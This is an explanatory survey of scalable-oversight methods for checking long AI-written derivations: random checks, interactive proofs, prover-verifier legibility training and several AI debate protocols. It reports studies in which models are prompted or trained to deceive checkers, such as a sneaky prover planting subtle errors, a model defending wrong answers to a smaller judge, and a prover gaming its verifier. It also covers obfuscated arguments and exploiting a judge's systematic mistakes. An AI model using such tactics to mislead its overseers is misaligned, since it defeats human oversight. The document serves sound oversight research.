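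Mathematical proofs are closer to the derivations an AI might give. *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought* (Selden and Selden, 2000) describes how a mathematician checks a proof by asking and answering questions along the way. For example, if part of a proof about all numbers begins "Let x be a number", the reader has to check that x does not already have another meaning. The proof doesn't include a reminder to check this, so a reader can go through every line without doing it.

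In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden asked eight undergraduates studying mathematics or training to teach it to judge four student-written arguments for a single theorem, which Weber (2008) gives as "If 3 divides n², then 3 divides n". The students' judgements were about as accurate as guessing. They tended to focus on surface features, and Selden and Selden suspected that neither the students nor their teachers realised how limited the students' ability to check proofs was. The study was small and exploratory, but Weber reports that research has found the same weakness in mathematics teachers.

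An argument can fail to prove this theorem even if every line is correct. Suppose someone assumes that n is a multiple of 3, writes n = 3k, and finds that n² = 9k², which is also a multiple of 3. A reader who checks only the algebra will accept this argument, but it proves the converse, that if 3 divides n, then 3 divides n².

AI has made the surface features of an argument even less useful for judging whether it is correct. Kontorovich notes that mathematicians judge human authors partly by their exposition. But in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that AI-written arguments always look convincing, whether they are right or wrong.

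Professional mathematicians can also disagree about whether an argument is a valid proof, although many writers have assumed that they are much better at judging proofs. Weber (2015) collects statements to this effect, including a remark by Selden and Selden, who had not tested mathematicians, on the "unusual degree of agreement" among them about whether an argument is correct. In 2013, Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was a valid proof, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who accepted it usually did not change their minds when they read another mathematician's objection. Some of this disagreement concerned how much a proof may leave out, so the result is not a rate of missed errors. It does suggest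 that pointing out a possible gap will not always settle whether a step is acceptable.

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break difficult reasoning into small tasks, tried what it called factored evaluation, giving each judge only one step of an argument. A judge who never sees the final conclusion cannot be swayed by whether it is believable. In experiments from 2020 that Zhang and colleagues summarise, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

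Suppose a different judge checks each step of an argument, each judge wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, and a single objection is enough to reject the argument. If the judges' errors are independent, they will reject a valid forty-step argument 87% of the time. Requiring two objections would reduce these false rejections but let more invalid arguments through. Judges who see only one step can also miss inconsistencies between steps. If "by 30 June" includes that day in step 3 but excludes it in step 30, each step may look fine to its own judge.

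A more recent study, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write three proofs of each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, which cover geometry and number theory. An AI judge flagged errors in 29 of the 1,395 proofs. Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, reviewed all 29 reports and upheld 26. The other three were false alarms about two propositions on square numbers. The judge had marked the proofs as wrong for omitting cubes, which appeared in the published proofs it used for comparison but not in the propositions.

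This gives some support to Paul Christiano's view that people can usually confirm a flaw once it has been correctly reported. The reviewers did not approve every report, although the mathematics was elementary and they were checking results for their own paper. Their review is much weaker evidence about errors that the AI judge missed. The judge was told to presume each proof valid unless it found one of three kinds of defect, and the experts read only 18 of the proofs it had passed, all from the 371 that took a different route from the published proof. They found no errors, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15% in the group it came from.

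The three runs also show that errors need not be independent. Four propositions had a confirmed error in two runs, and none had one in all three. If errors had fallen on propositions at random, about 0.5 propositions would be expected to have errors in two runs. Four is a small number, but the overlap is plausible because the errors occurred mostly in difficult propositions. The published proofs averaged 755 words for propositions the AI got wrong and 153 words for those where the AI's proof cited exactly the same earlier results. An overseer who asks an AI to prove a hard result twice and compares the answers will therefore probably catch fewer errors than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

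## Questioning one AI with random checks and training it to write readable solutions

An overseer can learn more by asking an AI questions it could not prepare for than by asking it for a second derivation. Computer scientists have studied such questioning since the 1980s as interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true (Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026). Here the prover is the AI, and the verifier is the overseer or a program the overseer runs.

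The verifier chooses its questions at random. The procedure must have protocol soundness, meaning it rarely accepts a false claim whatever the AI does, and protocol completeness, meaning it usually accepts a true claim from an honest AI. It needs both because rejecting every claim would give perfect protocol soundness, and accepting every claim would give perfect protocol completeness.

### A random test that a wrong answer often fails

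Rusins Freivalds published a simple check of this kind in 1977. It tests whether someone has multiplied two matrices, or tables of numbers, correctly. Suppose the builder has two sites and can buy from two suppliers. The north site needs 10 crates of bolts and 5 of nuts, and the south site needs 4 and 8. Supplier X charges $200 for a crate of bolts and $100 for a crate of nuts, while supplier Y charges $180 and $120. Multiplying the table of crates by the table of prices gives what each site would pay each supplier. The AI returns this answer:

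| | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---|---|
| North site | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| South site | $1,600 | $1,580 |

The last figure should be $1,680. To test the table without recalculating each entry, the manager tosses a coin for each supplier and keeps the suppliers whose coins land heads. If both do, the manager adds their prices, which gives $380 for bolts and $220 for nuts. At those prices the south site pays 4 × $380 + 8 × $220 = $3,280. The AI's two figures for the south site add up to only $3,180, so the table is wrong. The manager also finds the error if only Y's coin lands heads, but misses it if only X's does or neither does, so the wrong table passes half of the time.

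No wrong table of any size has a better chance of passing than that. If the manager has tossed the coins for every supplier except one with a wrong entry, the AI's figures for that entry's site are off by some total, which may be zero. Including the last supplier changes that total, so it can't be zero both with and without that supplier. At least one result of the last toss therefore exposes the table.

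If the manager tosses the coins again for each round, a wrong table passes five rounds with probability at most (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A correct table always passes if the manager makes no arithmetic mistakes. The AI has to hand over its table before the manager tosses the coins, because an AI that knew Y would be left out could write anything in Y's column.

Freivalds' check saves more computation as the tables get larger. For tables with 20 rows and 20 columns, Zhang and colleagues count 15,600 additions and multiplications to compute the product directly and 11,700 to run five rounds of the check. For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the same formulas give about 2 billion and 30 million.

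### Why reading a sample of the steps is weaker

A wrong entry in the product changes the result of the check for at least half of the possible coin tosses, but an invalid step in an ordinary derivation may be visible only to someone who reads that step. If one of J steps is invalid and the manager reads k different steps at random, the chance of finding it is k/J. To have a 95% chance of finding an invalid step in the ten-thousand-step derivation, the manager has to read 9,500 steps, which saves less than an hour and a half of the almost twenty-eight hours it takes to read them all.

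Sampling works much better when there are many errors. If 5% of the steps are invalid, checking 59 steps at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid step. An overseer can use samples to learn how careless an AI usually is, but they offer little protection against an AI that makes a single well-placed mistake.

Chen and colleagues study when spot checks are enough for tasks that rely on human judgement, such as deciding whether every passage of a long contract is right. They model the human judge as an oracle, a black box whose answers count as correct, and try to consult it as rarely as possible. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no procedure with a single prover can keep these consultations rare for every task. If the result depends on every answer the judge gives, the verifier has to check them all.

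The saving is possible when the task is robust, meaning the result stays the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. In Adams and Levine's telephone survey, the conclusion that at least 600 people are Democrats is robust because it is false only if at least 30 of the 629 people who said they were Democrats were wrong. Calling back 59 of those 629 gives a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 30. The conclusion that exactly 629 people are Democrats is not robust, so checking it equally well means calling back 950 of the 1,000 people surveyed.

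Even in a robust task, the AI could lie about which questions came up, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues have the AI first send checksums, short numbers computed from its full list of questions and answers, so that it cannot freely rewrite the list to suit the spot checks. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement for tasks that rely on human judgement, since people make mistakes anyway, and that asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can add it. A chain of deductions usually isn't robust, because one invalid step can leave the conclusion unsupported.

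An author can, however, rewrite a formal derivation so that an error anywhere spreads through the whole text. As a simple case, suppose someone stores two numbers as the heights of a straight line at two points, then writes down the line's height at 1,000 points. Changing either number gives a different line, and two different lines meet at most once, so at least 999 of the 1,000 heights change. Comparing the two versions at one random point therefore reveals the change at least 99.9% of the time. Longer lists of numbers need curves instead of lines, but different curves of the right kind also meet at only a few points.

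Probabilistically checkable proofs apply this idea to a whole derivation. The author encodes the lines of the derivation together with the test of whether each one follows, and the verifier also checks that the text is close to a genuine encoding. Computer scientists proved in the early 1990s that an author can rewrite any formal proof this way. The verifier reads a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. This test always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. The verifier can repeat it to make the chance of accepting a false statement as small as they want.

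People don't write arguments like this because nobody could read them. Each symbol depends on many parts of the derivation and means nothing on its own, so the manager would see a huge list of numbers instead of statements about clauses and crates. Passing the test would show that the conclusion follows, but not why. The author also has to put the contract into a formal language first, and a computer can then usually check every line of the original derivation anyway.

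### Questioning by a person who makes mistakes

The verifier in a classical interactive proof carries out every check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule with ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. This means the schedule must meet 100 requirements. Each session has one for availability, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions has two, one against sharing a room at the same time and one against sharing a speaker at the same time.

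The organiser lists these requirements and sets a maximum number of rounds before questioning begins. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the requirement concerns a speaker called Lee, whose keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 overlaps with a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails whatever the AI replies. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails or if the rounds run out before enough checks have passed, and otherwise accepts it.

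How many passes are enough depends on two bounds. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. It is 1/2 for Freivalds' check and 99/100 for the schedule, where a single broken requirement may be the only one. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so its chance of passing a round is at most

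q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass. If they tolerate a risk δ of accepting a false claim, they accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% risk. With Freivalds' check and a person who never makes mistakes, the score doubles with each pass and reaches 32 after five. If the person carries out only 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.55 and the score is 19.9 after five passes, so the claim needs a sixth.

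This rule works because, if the claim is false, the score behaves like the money of a gambler whose bets are never in their favour, however cleverly the AI adapts its answers. If that gambler starts with $1 and can't go into debt, they have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how plausible it was beforehand, so a score of 20 doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true.

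Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the AI always answers properly and the person carries out 90% of checks correctly, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of passing six rounds. Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which the person is just over 99% reliable and the AI answers properly 99% of the time. Five rounds of Freivalds' check then accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time. In this case, five is the only number of rounds that guarantees accepting a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

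Multiplying the same 20-by-20 tables directly is an exact check, but in this example the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a false claim could be as high as 6.2%. Five easier checks do better than one complete check here only because of the assumed difficulty of each task. Halving the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication would make it meet both limits too.

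The schedule shows how much weaker random sampling is. With a 90% reliable organiser and the same 5% limit, the rule requires 332 passes, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives them all is practically zero. If the organiser made no mistakes, checking all 100 requirements once would show whether the claim is true.

An organiser would normally want to follow up on suspicious answers as well as draw requirements at random. The guarantee allows this, but follow-up questions don't count towards it, because the AI's answers can influence what the organiser checks. If only a fifth of the questions are random, the number of passes required rises to 1,663. Follow-up questions may find more errors in practice, but nobody can quantify that benefit in advance for every strategy an AI might use.

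The value of c is also hard to justify. It has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the AI gives accurate answers in a form that is confusing to check. An average success rate from an experiment would not establish this, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet measured how reliably people do these checks.

### What the checks reveal about the AI

As with any derivation, the organiser can check the schedule without knowing how the AI produced it. The limit on accepting false claims holds even if the AI has unlimited computing power and any hidden information. Lee's two sessions overlap whether the AI misread the records, guessed or tried to deceive the organiser. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency".

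The guarantee for true claims depends on the AI's behaviour, since an AI that cites the wrong records can make a true claim fail. Both guarantees cover only a single claim. If an AI submits a new false answer after every rejection, and each has a 5% chance of being accepted, there is a 64% chance that one will be accepted within twenty reviews.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations without human participants, in which one language model defended an answer and a second questioned it. The second model could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the part it considered weakest. The test questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged.

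| Questions | Answering model | Checking model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

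Haiku was a useful checker on the easier questions. On the harder ones, only 15% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 20% of Sonnet's final answers overall. The difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's acceptance clearly didn't indicate a good answer. This may be because Haiku lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

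In another test, Sonnet had the correct answers to the GPQA questions and was told to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. When Sonnet was also told that its checker was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku did so in 18. These results concern ordinary questioning, since the checking models used neither random checks nor the score.

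### Training an AI to write solutions people can check

How reliably a person checks an answer depends partly on how clearly the AI has written it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call text legible if people can easily check whether it is correct, even if it doesn't describe how the model found the answer. Their experiments at OpenAI used grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old.

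In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

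To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, called the prover, against a verifier model whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. They first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the next round, they trained a new verifier on the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions too, so that the same tricks would no longer work.

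The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. One of its solutions concerns two flatmates who need to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. The only error is that it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pay $100 instead of $75.

In the main experiment with people, 75 raters made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution and no paper or calculator. After several rounds of training, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and raters judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's. The finding that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors is less certain, because it comes from a pilot with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or improved with practice.

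Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the prover only for high ratings from the verifier. The prover learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and its accuracy fell below 20%.

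The readable model was also less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the readable model's accuracy improved half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the readable model and 80% for the other.

These raters judged solutions to short, elementary problems, while a manager may have to check a ten-thousand-step derivation. The researchers also needed an answer key to train the models, and they counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right, even if a step was invalid. The manager has no answer key and has to rely on the steps.

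Part of the tax may arise because the same text has to help the model find the answer and help a reader check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer in whatever way works best and training another to turn its work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver for accuracy, left it unchanged and then trained a translator to restate its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer, even if it was wrong.

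The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time. Translation reduced accuracy very little because the translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game answered only 22.3% correctly. But that model was not allowed to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been another main cause of its low score.

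They observed that the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily. A translation can also keep the solver's final answer without keeping its reasoning. This isn't a problem for an overseer who checks every step, but a short, tidy solution may make people less inclined to do so.

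## Debate between two AIs over a derivation too long to read

A manager who can't spend twenty-eight hours on a derivation could ask a second AI to read it and name a step that doesn't follow. The manager has no more reason to trust this AI than the one that wrote the derivation, but can check the single step it names. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game based on this idea, in which two AIs take turns making short statements and a judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

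Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experience can show whether this is true of a particular kind of question.

### How a dispute narrows to one question

Arguments often grow long because they branch into many points. In a debate, each statement answers the one before it, so the judge follows a single path. Irving and colleagues imagine someone asking where to go on holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first AI objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of each place's advantages. If both AIs always choose their best reply, the points they leave out would not have changed the result.

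The AIs can also narrow a dispute about a long calculation. Suppose the builder has 1,024 invoices, and one AI, the proposer, claims that they total $739,100. The true total is $740,000, but the proposer has counted invoice 700 as $100 instead of $1,000. Another AI, the critic, disputes the claim.

The proposer now has to split its total in two. It gives $360,000 for invoices 1 to 512 and $379,100 for invoices 513 to 1,024, and the manager checks that these add up to $739,100. The critic says the second half is wrong, and the proposer splits that half in the same way. The dispute narrows to invoices 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and after ten halvings only invoice 700 is left. The manager opens it, sees $1,000 and decides for the critic. If each check takes ten seconds, the ten additions and the one invoice take less than two minutes, while checking all 1,024 invoices would take almost three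 hours.

If the total is wrong, at least one of the two subtotals is wrong too, so the critic can always name a false one, whichever half the proposer puts the error in. If the total is correct and the proposer answers honestly, every part is correct, and the last invoice the manager checks will match the proposer's figure no matter which parts the critic disputes.

For a derivation, the proposer states what it has established after half of the steps, such as the balance and the penalties carried over so far, and the critic says whether the error comes before or after that point. They repeat this on the half the critic picks until one step is left, which takes fourteen rounds for ten thousand steps. Whether the dispute is over a derivation or a total of invoices, the critic must know which half is wrong. An AI can find this out for invoices by adding them up, but not every argument can be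 checked so easily.

### What the theorems guarantee

Irving and colleagues also asked how far debate could extend a judge's abilities in principle. They replaced the person with a fast algorithm and assumed that both AIs play perfectly. The judge can answer the questions in P without help, and those in NP with a single AI that supplies certificates. If the number of statements in a debate can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE. This class contains the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially long, such as how many primes there are below some enormous number. The AIs can debate this count as they debated the total of the invoices, until the judge has to test only one number.

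This theorem assumes AIs with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any investigation of scalable oversight should centre on learning, although it acknowledges that the theorem makes it tempting to infer that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the honest AI's work to be feasible as well as the judge's. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

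1. The proposer writes out the whole derivation.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier reads that step and whatever it draws on, and asks a person at most one question about it.

If the derivation has T steps, the honest AI must do work roughly proportional to T log T, only a little more than deriving the answer takes. It wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer stays the same however long the derivation is.

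Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must inspect, from the debate and the original input, to judge the debate. Suppose the AIs disagree about the output of a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes down every gate's output, and the critic names one gate whose output is wrong. The verifier reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits if the circuit has s gates, and then the gate's two inputs and its output, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million gates, this is about 23 bits, and doubling the size of the circuit adds only one. No protocol could do much better in general, because a question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires inspecting at least log₂ n bits.

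Bits are an imperfect measure of an overseer's time. Anyone can check an "and" gate at a glance, but a step about penalties may draw on three clauses that the manager has to read and understand. The result still shows that a longer derivation need not mean more reading for the overseer, provided the critic finds the error.

Debate assumes that the two AIs have the same abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that these assumptions are realistic. If the critic overlooks the bad step, or the AIs have learned to cooperate, the manager hears no objection and accepts a false conclusion.

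### The person in the theorem

Doubly-efficient debate treats the person as an oracle, the same kind of black box that Chen and colleagues use for questioning a single AI. The oracle answers small questions, such as whether a clause covers a particular delivery, and the theorem assumes its answers are correct. The AIs use what they learned in training to try to predict what people would answer. Only the questions that the verifier puts to actual people count towards the human effort required.

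The black box, which stands for human judgement, is also a reason to use two AIs. Theorems about checking a proof from a single prover, including the one on probabilistically checkable proofs, do not hold in general when a calculation consults a black box. The theorems require precise rules for every step, and nobody can write down the rules of human judgement. A second AI acting as critic makes such rules unnecessary because it can point to the black-box answer it disputes, and the verifier can then ask a person whether that answer is right.

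Debate therefore guarantees only the verdict that the person's own answers imply. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a plain-language account of this work, describes the aim as giving AIs the same incentives in training that they would have under unlimited human judgement. If the manager mistakenly thinks that "by 30 June" excludes 30 June, an ideal debate leads to the verdict the manager would have reached by reading all ten thousand steps with that misunderstanding.

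Relying on the manager's answer is reasonable for the invoices because the manager can read an invoice. In the dispute about the cracked bolts, the manager can only guess whether the line about hydrogen is true, but the theorem still assumes the guess is correct. The theorem requires an overseer who is competent on the premises and steps where a dispute can end, so it gives no guarantee for premises that no human can judge. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

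People also disagree with each other. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one, predicting that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this, the verifier asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the prediction. The sample size grows with the square of a number K, which limits how much small errors in such predictions can change the final result. The sample size does not grow with the length of the review.

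The number of answers required doesn't grow, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, it is about 20 million under the constants in the published protocol, although the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants. K can also be as high as the number of steps, in which case the method saves nothing. The simpler protocol works better for a derivation from a contract and a ledger, as long as every small question has a definite answer.

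### Arguments whose flaw neither AI can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters found many ways to mislead, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, when debaters gave evasive answers, a new rule required them to make explicit claims that the opponent could dispute. Others made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant. To prevent this with AI debaters, the researchers proposed saving a copy of the AI when it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate turned to next.

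They had no such remedy for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. The debater splits the range of possible smallest factors in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which. Anyone who could reliably tell could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

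In the dispute about the invoices, a critic that knew only that the total was wrong would have to guess in each of the ten rounds. Its chance of arriving at invoice 700 would be 1 in 1,024, no better than opening one invoice at random.

The honest debater can also offer a proof that the fast test never mistakes a prime for a non-prime. But the dishonest debater can reply that some step must be wrong and that they can't say which. The judge then sees two complicated arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost any step in the dishonest one.

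No simple rule for the judge solves this. If the judge accepts an argument until somebody finds a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists it has a flaw, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, even a valid one.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect RSA-2048 itself to defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that errors in the proof would be much easier to find than factors, so failing to find an error is good evidence for the proof but not for the claims about factors. They could not draw this distinction for the physics questions in their own debates, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for each of these questions.

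A debater can choose a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim with another one in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false claims to support almost anything, even if they don't know which claims are false.

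Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and depended on many claims. Two reached about 30 claims before they were half written. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

If the proposer writes out every step of the ten-thousand-step ledger derivation and the critic can check them all, as in doubly-efficient debate, the critic will find the invalid step and obfuscation isn't a problem. But an AI may reach its conclusion through shortcuts learned in training that work well and mean nothing to a person. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers what happens when the AI has to replace such shortcuts with steps that people can judge. If an argument has 10,000 shortcuts and each expands into 10,000 steps, the full derivation has 100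 million steps. The AIs could avoid most of this work by expanding only the shortcut that the critic disputes, for a total of 20,000 steps. This fails if the critic can't tell which shortcut gave a false result, because it then has to expand them all.

Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more things than they could prove to a layperson in steps the layperson can follow. They conclude that overseers may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw, or robust enough that it would fail only if it contained many flaws.

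### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the critic find the flaw. In its protocol, first published in 2025, a prover splits its claim into parts and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low. The AIs repeat this process on that part until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge.

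The prover earns rewards mainly by predicting whether the estimator's figures are too high or too low. These errors can show up when the estimator's figures conflict with its figures from the previous round or with the person's final answer. A prover that can't identify where its own argument fails has trouble predicting these errors.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one part is false, which makes the whole claim false, and give each part a 10% chance of being the false one. Any part the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator's figure was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover can therefore gain very little by obfuscating.

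By the protocol soundness theorem, for every prover there is an estimator that ensures a low average reward for lying without needing too much more computing power than the prover. The extra computing power depends heavily on q, the number of parts in each split, because its formula contains the factor 2³ᵠ. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

Protocol completeness, the guarantee for an honest prover, also requires the argument to be stable. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small ρ. Without this condition, an estimator could hide a large error about the whole claim in many tiny errors about its parts. The first preprint defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects the theorem.

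Deductive arguments are about as unstable as an argument can be. Suppose exactly one of a derivation's n steps is invalid, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step has a 1/n chance of being wrong, but the derivation is certain to fail, so ρ is n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as their example of arguments that depend very precisely on each part. They suggest that future protocols could require computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

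The protocol probably does not solve the practical problem. It protects the overseer from false conclusions by rejecting every unstable argument, including correct ones. An honest AI that knows only an unstable argument for a true claim will lose the debate, and the overseer will wrongly reject the claim, even if the opponent also knows that it is true.

The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one by repeatedly comparing its estimates with the true answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge nobody could do in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good one. Even then, the guarantee is an average over many questions, so it does little to help the manager decide whether to trust the verdict on one $40,000 payment.

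### Letting the critic reject fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol. The proposer splits its claim into parts and says which of them are true. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic draws one part at random, favoring parts that matter more, and the debate continues with that part until a person can judge it.

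In the main example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer has lied about at least 17 of the 66. In that case, checking one of the 66 at random exposes a lie more than a quarter of the time, and checking eleven does so at least 95% of the time. If the proposer says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could be enough to create the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the critic can win just by pointing out that a single lie could be enough.

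The savings are larger when the papers themselves need splitting. Suppose there are three levels of splitting, with 99 parts per split, and each level is as robust as in the 66-paper case. One run of the debate then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 191 runs expose it 95% of the time. Checking everything would require answering about 970,000 small questions.

This critic needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts but doesn't need to know which part is false, so an obfuscated argument gives the proposer no advantage. The guarantee also covers each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

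Li and colleagues use the same measure of sensitivity as the earlier protocol, so a conclusion that needs all n of its steps still has a sensitivity of n. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better than theirs. For a derivation of ten thousand separate steps, somebody therefore has to check on the order of ten thousand.

The critic can read the whole derivation in the human's place. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would leave the human only one question to answer, though the AIs would still have to go through the whole argument. An AI can easily read ten thousand steps about crates and penalties, so the manager's derivation suits debate despite its extreme sensitivity. Debate becomes difficult when an argument is too large for even the AIs to work through.

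### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

Suppose the manager regularly misreads one supplier's handwritten 7s as 1s, and only one of the 1,024 invoices is affected. If the manager checked a few invoices at random, this weakness would rarely matter. But in a debate, a dishonest critic can dispute a correct total and lead the manager to the misread invoice. A dishonest proposer can instead reduce the total to match the misreading, and the manager will confirm it. The manager's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a debate will reach the right answer, because a dishonest AI will look for the questions the manager gets wrong.

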